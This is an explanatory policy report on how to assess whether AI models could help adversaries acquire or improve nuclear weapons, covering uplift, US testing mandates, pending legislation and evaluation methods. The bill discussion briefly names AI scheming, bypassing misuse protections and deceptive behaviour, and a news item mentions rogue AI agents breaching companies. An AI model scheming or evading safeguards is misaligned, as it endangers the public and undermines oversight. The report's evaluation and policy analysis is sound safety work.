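# Assessing whether AI could help an adversary acquire, improve or hide nuclear weapons

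## What would it mean for AI to advance a nuclear weapons capability?

A nuclear weapon draws its explosive energy from a chain reaction in fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Nine states have such weapons. Nearly all the others have promised under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) not to acquire them, and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear sites by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the political scientists Allison and Herzog credit these arrangements with keeping the number at nine. Diplomacy around nuclear weapons has worsened lately. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the NPT's review conference that year ended without an agreed document (Perry World House, *Emerging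 Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026).

Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, technology leaders have warned policymakers that widely available AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile and nonproliferation, now leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before testing whether a model gives dangerous help, evaluators have to decide what counts as help, which depends a good deal on who receives it and at what stage of their work.

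### The stages of a weapons programme

Broadly, a programme has to obtain fissile material, turn it into a working device (weaponisation), and find a means of delivery such as a missile or an aircraft. It usually also has to hide all of this work from the start, although a state that no longer fears detection can race openly for a weapon. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution*, a study funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, divide the process slightly more finely, starting with research and development. They stress that a proliferator must master every stage, so good progress on one is of little use while another is stalled.

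Programmes have most often stuck at the first stage, acquiring weapons-usable material. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* they call this the most significant technological barrier to a bomb. Uranium is common, but only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the fissile isotope, and separating it from the rest takes specialised facilities, money and time. Plutonium has to be extracted from reactor fuel by chemical reprocessing. An AI model produces text, code and designs, so it cannot itself supply either material.

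Material production is also the easiest stage for outsiders to detect. Enrichment and reprocessing tend to give off detectable emissions or need large buildings, whereas weaponisation can take place in small laboratories. Allison and Herzog say this is why monitoring has long focused on fissile material. Under IAEA safeguards, governments declare their nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and inspectors check for diversion to weapons and for undeclared material.

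Some states face a lower barrier than others, and Iran shows how far a state can lower it without building a weapon. *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives several estimates of how long Iran would need. In March 2022 a US official estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon in as little as a week. The next month another official put the remaining weaponisation work at about a year. In 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told Congress that Iran would need "several months", but did not explain his assumptions. These estimates predate the American and Israeli airstrikes of 2025 and 2026, and Iran's present position is unclear. US intelligence also assessed that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003 and, as of 2025, was not building a weapon. On the 2022 figures, a state with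 a large enrichment industry would need much longer for weaponisation, which is largely a matter of knowledge and engineering, than for producing the uranium.

AI might conceivably lower the material barrier too. Several experts interviewed by Shaw and colleagues worried that AI combined with advanced manufacturing could make secret enrichment easier, partly because enrichment technology has already become cheaper and less conspicuous. The study did not measure this effect. The same experts also emphasised how hard it is to create and sustain a nuclear weapons enterprise.

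### Three kinds of actor

A non-state group, such as a terrorist organisation, starts with the least. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, think a modern weapon is probably beyond such a group, but that one might be able to build a crude device from information that is already public. If they are right, the group is held back by a lack of material, and more information would not help it much. The AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, which ran workshops with nuclear experts in 2025, takes the same view in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two papers were independent, because Lackner and Kara's paper came out of the same workshops, which the Forum paid for.

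The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a report to the US Congress, likewise ranks a device improvised from fissile material as a likelier threat than terrorists obtaining a finished weapon from a state. A "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, is likelier still. Its materials are easier to get, and it poses far less danger to life. It is not a nuclear weapon, but the US government tests AI models for radiological as well as nuclear risk.

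A state seeking its first weapon has territory, a budget, engineers and some industry, but inspectors and foreign intelligence services are watching it. Allison and Herzog argue that AI lowers the technical barriers for such states, so a government once put off by the difficulty may come to think a bomb feasible. They acknowledge the scholar Alexander Montgomery's contrary view that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as earlier proliferators struggled with complicated hardware. They reply that commercial AI is now so common that most states already have people who can use it well, which seems to me only a partial answer.

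It deals with the shortage of AI users, but those users still have to work with nuclear engineers. Bajema and Zarka's experts observed that the two sets of skills are rarely found in the same team or even the same institution.

A state with an arsenal already has material, working designs and missiles. It wants speed, reliability, lower cost or new types of weapon. Brandon Williams, the NNSA's administrator, gives an American example in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026). He describes Aires Tide, a vehicle for measuring the conditions that a weapon would meet on the way to its target. Government scientists designed it with a commercial frontier model, which they ran on classified computers with no outside connection, and used 3D printing to make it. Williams adds that an ordinary user could not ask AI for a weapon design and expect anything useful back.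 That may well be true, but it is an official's assurance about his own field, not a test result.

The effect of a general-purpose model depends on who uses it. A non-state group might get a clear explanation of physics that it cannot use without fissile material. A state seeking its first weapon might solve an engineering problem months sooner than its staff would have alone. A state with an arsenal could connect the model to decades of classified data and some of the world's fastest computers, and shorten design work it would have finished anyway.

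Greater capability does not make an adversary want a nuclear weapon. Bajema and Zarka criticize the literature for focusing on capability and neglecting intent, and the experts they interviewed pointed out that most non-state groups, and many states, prefer methods they already know.

### Uplift and the counterfactual baseline

Uplift is the extra ability an actor gains from AI, compared with what the same actor could do with other available tools. This definition covers both novices and skilled actors, though Bajema and Zarka apply the word only to novices and use "raising the ceiling" for cases where AI makes an already skilled actor better.

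Uplift is the improvement over the counterfactual baseline, which is what the actor could achieve without the AI system under test, for instance with textbooks, search engines and hired experts. Suppose a team with those resources solves six out of ten test problems, and a comparable team that also has the model solves seven. The uplift is one problem, but someone who saw only the second team's score might credit the model with all seven.

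Choosing the baseline is harder than calculating the uplift from it. A national laboratory can call on experts that a small group of amateurs cannot, so the same model can give them quite different amounts of uplift. The result also depends on whether the baseline includes older AI. Some of the experts Lackner and Kara consulted noted that rapid sifting of large amounts of data is not unique to the newest models, so they were unsure how much the newest ones add. A model may be much more useful than a search engine but barely more useful than last year's free model. The comparison with the search engine measures the effect of AI in general. A company deciding whether to release a model mostly needs the comparison with the older model, which measures the effect of one more release.

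Uplift on a task is also different from uplift to a programme. The Iran estimates make this easy to see, because the US assessment assumed that material production and weaponisation could go on in parallel. In that case the total time is simply the longer of the two:

time to a weapon = max(time for material, time for weaponisation)

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the time Iran would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb at a year or more, and US intelligence estimated that weaponisation would take a year. If Iran did both in parallel, an AI that halved the weaponisation time would still have left the total at a year. By 2022, Iran needed only about a week to produce the material, so the same saving would have cut the total to roughly six months. This simplified calculation ignores delivery, secret facilities and anything going wrong, but it shows that a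 tester cannot judge a model's danger from its score without knowing what else the actor lacks.

### Four kinds of help

The most familiar kind of help is finding and combining information. A model can read many scattered public documents and draw conclusions that few people would have the patience or training to reach. Experts in the workshops that Lackner and Kara report generally considered this the main risk to the security of nuclear sites. It is hard to police because each document may be harmless on its own.

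Teaching and troubleshooting is more interactive, with the user explaining what went wrong and the model suggesting why. Interviewees in the study by Shaw and colleagues feared that AI could spread esoteric and even tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people normally pick up through practice. Bajema and Zarka's experts were less worried because, in their experience, someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers. Models also make things up, and a beginner would struggle to notice. These are good reasons to doubt that AI would help beginners much, but they apply less to a competent engineer working just outside their own specialty, who can spot a bad answer and needs only a few good ones.

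AI could also help with computation and engineering, through faster simulation, better designs, new materials and more efficient manufacturing. The Department of Energy's *AI*, a web page on the technology's national security uses, describes "surrogate models" that speed up the simulations used in stockpile maintenance. A surrogate model learns from the results of a slow, detailed simulation and then gives approximate answers much faster. It needs good training data, which in this field is usually classified or scarce, so states that already have weapons have an advantage. Many of these tools are specialised systems, not chatbots. Allison and Herzog warn against taking too much comfort from that, because companies train general-purpose models to be good at all mathematics, coding and science, and some of that skill will carry over to weapons work even if nobody intends it.

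Finally, a model can act through software tools. An AI agent carries out a series of steps with little human intervention, such as searching the web, operating other programs and checking the results. It may use any of the other kinds of help along the way. The user receives finished work instead of advice, and so needs less skill and fewer colleagues. The work is still digital, so someone has to handle the material, though Bajema and Zarka expect that to change if AI becomes well integrated with robotics.

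### Nonproliferation, nuclear security and command

Two policy fields that people often confuse deal with these risks. Nonproliferation aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and of the technology and expertise to make them. Nuclear security protects nuclear materials and facilities against theft and sabotage. The National Academies describe one NNSA office that works on both, securing or eliminating dangerous materials and trying to limit the spread of know-how. A failure of security can quickly become a proliferation problem. In March 2026, during the fighting in Iran, the Congressional Research Service's *Security of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD)-Related Materials in the Iran Conflict* (2026) raised the possibility that the Iranian authorities would lose control of sensitive materials and that other states or terrorist groups would obtain them.

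Sources use the same terms differently. The Frontier Model Forum uses "nuclear security" to mean the protection of civilian materials and facilities, while Shaw and colleagues include everything that prevents nuclear war. A finding about "AI and nuclear security" may therefore concern a break-in at a storage site or the survival of a missile force.

The use of AI in nuclear command and launch decisions is a separate question, with a large literature. It concerns how states that already have weapons detect an attack, advise their leaders and decide whether to fire. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, who listed eight ways AI could be used in a nuclear enterprise. They considered research and development one of the less risky uses, and saw potentially extreme risk in AI that supports decisions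 about nuclear use. But they were ranking the risks of accident and escalation inside an existing nuclear force, whereas an adversary trying to acquire or improve a weapon would look for help with research.

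## Who must assess the risk, and to whom do they report?

In the United States, the White House, not Congress, created the duty to test AI models for nuclear risk. President Biden assigned it to the NNSA in an October 2024 memorandum, which President Trump rescinded in June 2026. The public text of its replacement does not contain the word "nuclear". Some testing probably continues, and several members of Congress want to require it by law, but it is hard to tell from public documents who, if anyone, must now do it.

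### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Department of Energy its first instructions on this risk. The department had 270 days to develop a plan for evaluating AI models and start carrying it out. Its evaluation tools had to cover outputs that could create a nuclear or nonproliferation threat, among other dangers. Developers of the largest models also had to report to the Commerce Department on the models' training and on the results of red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from a model, as a misuser would.

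Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation did not cancel a separate memorandum on AI and national security, which the order had called for and Biden had already issued. The mandate to test AI for nuclear risks therefore outlasted the order by more than sixteen months.

### National Security Memorandum 25

That document, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is usually called NSM-25. Biden signed it on 24 October 2024, and it divided the testing of frontier models among three agencies. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, would lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for models' ability to act on their own. The National Security Agency (NSA)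 would run classified tests of hacking ability. Nuclear risk was the only subject that Biden expressly excluded from Commerce's role, and he assigned it to the Department of Energy, which was to act mainly through the NNSA.

The NNSA had to develop "rapid systematic testing" of whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. It needed facilities for both classified and unclassified tests. Classified tests could draw on secret intelligence about threats and on Restricted Data, the legal category for information on nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. The NNSA also had to create automated tests, keep them up to date, and build an interface for human red-teamers.

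Testers also needed a way to get the models into their facilities. A classified computer network cannot simply connect to a company's servers, and a company will be wary of handing over a copy of its most valuable product. Biden therefore asked for technical and legal arrangements to move models to the test facilities quickly. These were to cover the government's own models, companies' proprietary models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The NNSA can test an open-weight model without its developer's cooperation, which is useful when the developer is foreign.

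The memorandum set three deadlines, counted from the day Biden signed it:

| Deadline | Date | The Department of Energy's duty |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 21 February 2025 | Seek to develop the capability for rapid, systematic testing |
| 180 days | 22 April 2025 | Complete initial evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of the NNSA receiving it at a suitable classification level |
| 270 days, then at least once a year | 21 July 2025 | Send the President an assessment, through the national security adviser |

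All three dates fell after Trump took office, so the work was left to his administration. The initial evaluations had to test the model largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training) or other changes that might improve its performance. Without the second test, evaluators could mistake a model's refusal to answer for an inability to answer.

In its yearly assessment, the department had to briefly summarise its findings on each model it had tested in the previous twelve months. It also had to say whether it recommended corrective action, including steps to prevent unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Finally, it had to state how adequate its own test methods were, which was a sensible requirement because a reassuring result from a poor test is weak evidence that a model is safe.

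The President would have learned from this what each model could do, but not necessarily who might use it or how much it would help them. Biden did not require the department to name an adversary or specify what that adversary could do without the model. The companies took part voluntarily, and the memorandum gave the department no power over them, so it could recommend corrections but not order them.

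Every agency that tested an AI model also had to share its findings within 30 days with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, subject to the rules on classified information. The institute was the government's main channel at the time for warning developers that a model could seriously harm public safety. A developer might therefore have heard about a nuclear problem from an office that did no nuclear testing, perhaps without the details needed to fix it.

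The day after Biden signed, the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) presented the NNSA as the government's lead for evaluating nuclear and radiological risk. The NNSA had already begun red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024, six months before it had this mandate.

### What Trump's memorandum replaced and what it kept

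The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, rescinds and replaces NSM-25 and "associated guidance". The department's second yearly assessment would have been due by late July.

In its *Fact Sheet* on the directive, the White House criticised NSM-25 for burdening the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and for making the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. None of the administration's stated reasons concerned nuclear testing, and neither the *Fact Sheet* nor NSPM-11 suggests that anyone had judged the testing a failure. NSPM-11 is mostly about getting advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster, from more suppliers, and ensuring that no company can switch it off. The nuclear testing duty seems to have gone because it was in the same document as policies that Trump disliked.

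Three of the duties in NSPM-11 have different purposes from the testing work, though they look like a continuation of it. Under one of them, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defence secretary), acting through the director of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. These methods are for checking that AI systems with high security requirements meet their specifications and continue to do so. A model could pass every check and still be able to help a foreign weapons designer. The Secretary of Energy, whose laboratories have the nuclear expertise, is not among the officials who must write the methods.

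The Secretary of Energy does share responsibility for partnerships with willing AI companies, also due within 120 days. These may include joint red-team exercises, but their purpose is to protect American AI from attack and theft. Trump's example is malicious distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Officials could also use the partnerships to test for nuclear misuse, but the text does not require them to.

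The intelligence provision is the most relevant to what an adversary might do. Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, including its uses, where it threatens US security. Evidence that a foreign weapons laboratory was designing warheads with AI would surely qualify. The Secretary of State must also prepare a strategy for working with allies on such threats and sharing findings with them. But the provision sets no deadline for the analysis, names no recipient, and does not specifically require analysis of nuclear programmes.

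### Does the testing continue?

The NNSA can presumably go on testing models as part of its ordinary nonproliferation work, because a president who withdraws an instruction to do something does not forbid it. The agency tested Claude before it had a mandate to do so.

Congress allows the NNSA to spend its money for AI research, programmes and computing only on its nuclear security missions (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*). Checking whether a chatbot could help someone build a bomb appears to fit comfortably within those missions. The NNSA's laboratories may also support AI security work for agencies outside the Department of Energy, such as CAISI, provided that the other agency pays the full cost and the nuclear work does not suffer.

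A classified annex to NSPM-11 was due by 3 September 2026. It would be a natural place for a duty to test AI for nuclear risks, and may contain one. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, which dealt partly with countering adversaries' use of AI, but Biden put the nuclear testing duty in the public text. If Trump has moved that duty into the annex, companies and most members of Congress can no longer read it.

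Public evidence of continuing work is thin. The Department of Energy says on an undated web page that it leads, through the NNSA, nuclear and radiological testing of frontier models, but it may have written this before the rescission. The only statement that clearly dates from after June comes from Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. She told Deseret News (2026), in an article of 6 August, that people in different parts of the government "are evaluating" risks to highly classified information, including nuclear information. She had reason to know, because she was promoting a bill to formalize such a team, but this is one politician's comment to a newspaper.

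The White House's later initiatives have concentrated on hacking. In August 2026 it finalised a voluntary testing framework, which *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects to the recent breaches of several companies by rogue AI agents. In the same week, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials and companies were working on further safety measures in secret, and that lawmakers were attacking the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". The secret measures could include tests for nuclear risks, but they could equally be limited to cyber security.

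### CAISI and its taskforce

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It is the office AI companies deal with most, though it does not lead on nuclear risk. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with misuse protections reduced or removed, so that testers can find information the protections would otherwise block.

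The May agreements also allow testing in classified environments. This is their most useful provision for nuclear assessments, because it gives the government a way to obtain a model and examine it where Restricted Data is present. NIST does not break down the 40 evaluations by type of risk, so it is unclear how many involved nuclear questions. A month after the agreements, Trump rescinded the memorandum that had made the Department of Energy responsible for assessing nuclear risks from AI.

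Nuclear specialists can take part through Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a taskforce that CAISI convenes. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its founding participants as the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce had grown by May 2026. Its members may join CAISI's evaluations and regularly give feedback on them. If NNSA experts still see new models, it is probably through TRAINS. But TRAINS is a coordinating body, and its members work for departments with their own priorities and budgets. If the Department of Energy stopped sending people, the published agreements would not require CAISI to replace them.

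*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, November 2026) described CAISI as a tiny office with no permanent leader, which had stopped publishing its research and whose staff were reporting to the White House. Under that arrangement, a worrying result could reach the President's advisers in a day. But the White House also wants AI adopted quickly, and if the office reports directly to it and publishes nothing, outsiders cannot check whether policy has influenced the findings.

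### The intelligence agencies

The NNSA can test what a model does for a skilled user, but those tests can't show whether Iranian or North Korean engineers use such a model, or whether their leaders want what it offers. Answering those questions is the job of the intelligence agencies, which collect information on foreign weapons programmes and estimate their progress. The Department of Energy's own intelligence office helps connect these agencies with the weapons laboratories.

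Under NSM-25, information flowed mainly to the test designers, who could use classified threat information to make their questions resemble problems a real adversary might have. Biden did not ask for an intelligence estimate of foreign weapons programmes that took the test results into account. NSPM-11 now requires intelligence officers to study foreign uses of AI, but nothing public requires anyone to give them measurements of how much those uses help. A proper assessment needs both the intelligence and the measurements, and neither president publicly ordered one.

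### Proposals in Congress

Two bills would put the Department of Energy's role into law. The broader one is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program under the Secretary of Energy, and developers of the largest models could not release them without taking part. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. According to the summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to require the Secretary of Energy...*, the programme is meant to give Congress data on many kinds of AI risk, including risks to national security, civil liberties and jobs, so nuclear weapons would be only one of its subjects.

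The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or ATOMIC Act, specifically addresses nuclear risk. Maloy introduced it with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, on 27 July 2026, less than two months after Trump rescinded NSM-25. It went to the House science committee, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). Under the bill, the NNSA would run a programme at the national laboratories to test advanced models for sensitive nuclear output, ways to bypass their misuse protections, and deceptive or unpredictable behaviour. The department would report to Congress within a year and then annually for the programme's seven-year life, with advice on whether more legislation was needed.

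The ATOMIC Act would apply to developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs in *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). They would have to give evaluators secure access and technical information. Deseret News also reports a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, and expects OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta to qualify. Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio told the newspaper that the bill was about research and did not put "guardrails" on anyone.

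The bill defines an "AI nuclear incident" as any of five things:

- a model generating information or assistance that is likely to serve the unlawful development, acquisition or use of a nuclear weapon or nuclear material
- a model generating Restricted Data
- loss of control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities
- a terrorist organisation or foreign adversary gaining access to such a system, or manipulating or interfering with it
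- scheming behaviour by an AI in relation to nuclear weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles

This definition is so wide that it covers both the misuse of a chatbot and the seizure of a nuclear site, and only the first two items are about the spread of knowledge. The first item also counts help that an adversary could have got without AI, so a model that repeated a helpful passage from a physics textbook might cause an "incident" while providing no uplift. Regulators may prefer counting too many incidents to counting too few, but Congress would then find it difficult to tell from the yearly totals whether the danger was growing.

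Asked about developers too small for the bill to cover, Caprio argued that testing the biggest companies would in effect test the others, because many smaller companies, such as China's DeepSeek, train their models on the answers of larger companies' models. This argument has some merit for what the models know, but not for their protections against misuse, because a copy can have much of the original's knowledge and few of its refusals. A company in China is also under no practical pressure to take part in an American programme. The NNSA would do better to download the open-weight models and test them directly.

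Both bills will lapse if they do not pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027.

The other possible vehicle is the yearly defence authorisation act. Congress had not agreed a final version for fiscal 2027 by 17 November 2026, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain. The House passed its bill on 22 July. The week before, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version, partly over military action against Iran (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine predicted that Congress would settle the act and the defence budget at the same time.

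Press accounts of the two bills describe several AI provisions. The House bill would create a system for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department. The Senate committee wants a department-wide system for using AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The reported provisions concern the American military's own AI, and none would require an assessment of how AI might help an adversary's nuclear programme.

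In the House committee's debate, Representative Bill Keating secured a requirement for a report, by 1 February 2027, on how American military operations have affected Iran's nuclear and missile capabilities (Salem, 2026, *House NDAA passes nuclear amendments, rejects Garamendi's and others*). The report must cover the effect on Iran's highly enriched uranium, whether its location can still be determined, and how long Iran would need to build a weapon. Anyone estimating that time in 2027 ought to consider whether AI has shortened the weaponisation work, but the amendment, as Salem describes it, does not include AI. Negotiators could still add it. Congress also often passes the yearly intelligence authorisation act as part of the defence act, so the same bill could require the intelligence agencies to assess the risk.

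### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, resembles CAISI. It tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to demand access. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft announced an agreement with the institute in May 2026, alongside its American one. When the British government gave the institute its present name in February 2025, it described the main dangers as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and did not mention nuclear weapons. Britain designs its own warheads and has experts who could test a model in secret, so the omission may only mean that somebody else does the work, though public documents do not identify who.

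The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. Companies that sign a code of practice published in July 2025 must assess four categories of risk, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and send the AI Office a report on each model. The Commission can fine companies that break the Act.

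European law is therefore much firmer than any public US rule now in force about who must assess the risk, but European regulators have less expertise. The AI Office has no weapons laboratory, and France, the only member state with nuclear weapons, is unlikely to share its secrets with a regulator in Brussels. In practice, a company has to judge its own model using unclassified information, and the officials who check the result have no classified test to compare it with. In the United States, government laboratories have the necessary knowledge, but there is no public obligation to use it.

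### What a threat report should contain

A report can meet its legal deadline and still be of little use to its reader. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015, sets public standards for American intelligence analysis. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, and separate evidence from assumptions and judgements. They must also consider alternative explanations and say whether and why their view has changed since the last report.

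The directive is easy to apply to AI, although AI is not its subject. "This model increases nuclear risk" is too vague to act on. A useful report would specify the actor, the stage of the programme and the baseline, including whether older AI models are part of that baseline.

Assessors should also label the kind of evidence they rely on, such as a test of a model, an intercepted message showing that a foreign engineer used one, or the opinion of an experienced weapons designer. Readers without a security clearance may not see the details, but an unclassified version of the assessment can usually still include the label. General Milley did not explain his estimate for Iran, so outsiders could not tell whether a new technology should change it.

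Likelihood is the chance that something happens, and confidence describes how good the basis for the judgement is. The directive defines likelihood terms by percentage ranges: "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, "likely" means 55 to 80 and "very likely" means 80 to 95. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, but low confidence in almost any figure for a secret programme that has barely been observed. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse them.

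For AI and nuclear weapons, the likelihood that matters is the difference the technology makes:

added likelihood = (chance of trying × chance of success, with AI) − (chance of trying × chance of success, without AI)

Suppose a state has a 10 percent chance of trying to build a weapon and, if it tries, a 20 percent chance of succeeding. The likelihood of a new weapon is then 2 percent. If AI raises the chance of success to 25 percent, the likelihood rises by half a percentage point, to 2.5 percent. If the state's leaders notice the improvement and the chance that they try rises to 12 percent, the likelihood becomes 3 percent, and the effect of AI has doubled. These numbers are made up, but they show why test results are not enough to assess the risk. The NNSA's experts can help estimate the chance of success, but people who study the government in question are needed to estimate whether it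 will try.

An analyst following the directive might write: "Over the next two years, general-purpose AI is unlikely to save more than six months of weaponisation work for a state that already enriches uranium, compared with the same engineers using search engines and older models." (This judgement is invented too.) The next sentence would give the analyst's level of confidence, perhaps low because the evidence came from tests with American scientists rather than from observing a foreign programme. The directive also asks analysts to identify developments that would change their uncertainty. These might include proof that a weapons laboratory had connected a model to its own design data, or a new model that did far better than its predecessors on the same tests.

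## How can an assessment be made repeatable?

An assessment is repeatable if a second team, following the same written procedure on the same model, would reach about the same answer. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a new model's higher score comes from the model or from the people who tested it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced draft guidance in January 2026, says that consistent practices for evaluating AI "are only beginning to emerge".

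Anthropic said in 2025 that the NNSA was still testing its Claude models, but the agency has not published its procedure. The steps below combine the duties that Biden gave the agency in NSM-25 with general practice, much of it from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain and France. The guidance covers automated tests, in which software marks the answers, and assumes that the tester has already picked an existing test. It does not cover red-teaming, expert assessment or studies of uplift, so a nuclear evaluator has to adapt it.

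| Step | What is public about the NNSA's practice |
|---|---|
| Choose an actor and a stage | NSM-25 let testers use threat intelligence. The NNSA has not named an actor. |
| Write the tasks | NSM-25 called for automated tests and human red-teaming. The NNSA has not published its tasks. |
| Fix the baseline | The NNSA has not published one. This step comes from general practice. |
| Elicit the model's best performance | NSM-25 required tests of largely unmodified models and, where appropriate, fine-tuned ones. The methods are not public. |
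| Grade against a written rubric | The NNSA has not published one. This step comes from general practice. |
| Review the classification of the results | NSM-25 provided for both classified and unclassified tests. The review process is not public. |
| Rerun the tasks on the next model | Anthropic reports repeated evaluations, but it is not public whether the NNSA reuses its tasks. |

### Choosing an actor and writing the tasks

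The team first writes down which actor it has in mind and which stage of a programme it is testing. Two teams that choose different actors can reach very different answers about the same model. AI companies do not yet have a shared understanding of threats and evaluations; the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* still describes this as an aim.

Next, the team lists the problems that the actor would have to solve at that stage and turns a sample of them into tasks. One team might write short exam questions, while another describes a failed experiment and asks the model why it failed. Both could say they had tested the same stage, but the first would have measured knowledge and the second troubleshooting. The International Network warns that wanting to automate grading leads testers to favour tasks that software can easily score. In this field those tasks are exam questions, although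 a competent engineer probably needs more help with the failed experiment.

Experts may also misjudge which tasks are hard. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes an analysis of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The question writers had labelled each question by difficulty, but the labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Weapons designers may predict difficulty no better, so the team should try its tasks on a few existing models before choosing the final set. If every model fails every task, or every model passes every task, the test cannot show differences between them.

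There is no public set of realistic weapons problems, so evaluators need guidance on building tests as well as running them. NIST released a draft of such guidance in August 2026, with a four-stage method for designing an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The method is general, so the weapons laboratories would still have to supply the nuclear content.

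### Fixing the baseline

To measure uplift, the team also needs people to attempt the tasks without the model. It has to specify their training, their tools, how long they get, and whether they may use older AI. If one team gives its comparison group a technical library and a week, and another gives its group a search engine and an afternoon, the second team will probably report more uplift from the same model, even if both calculate it correctly.

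The NNSA's public descriptions of its tests concern what a model produces. Wendin Smith, then the agency's head of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, described testing AI's "ability to generate outputs" that could pose nuclear or radiological risks (Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024)). A test of outputs has no comparison group, so it cannot measure uplift. But it is much easier to repeat, because testers do not have to recruit a similar group of people each time. An agency might reasonably run the output test on every model and run a study with a comparison group only on those that do unusually well.

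### Eliciting the model's best performance

A model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers try. One team might type each question once into an ordinary chat window, while another might let the model reason for longer, give it software tools, fine-tune it and remove its misuse protections.

The number of attempts alone can change the result enormously. Take a model that has a 20 percent chance of solving a task each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is:

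1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 67 percent

One team could report 20 percent and another 67 percent for the same model on the same task, if the first scores single attempts and the second counts a success when at least one of five attempts is correct. Which figure is more relevant depends on the actor. An experienced engineer can often pick the good answer out of five, while a beginner may be unable to tell which one it is.

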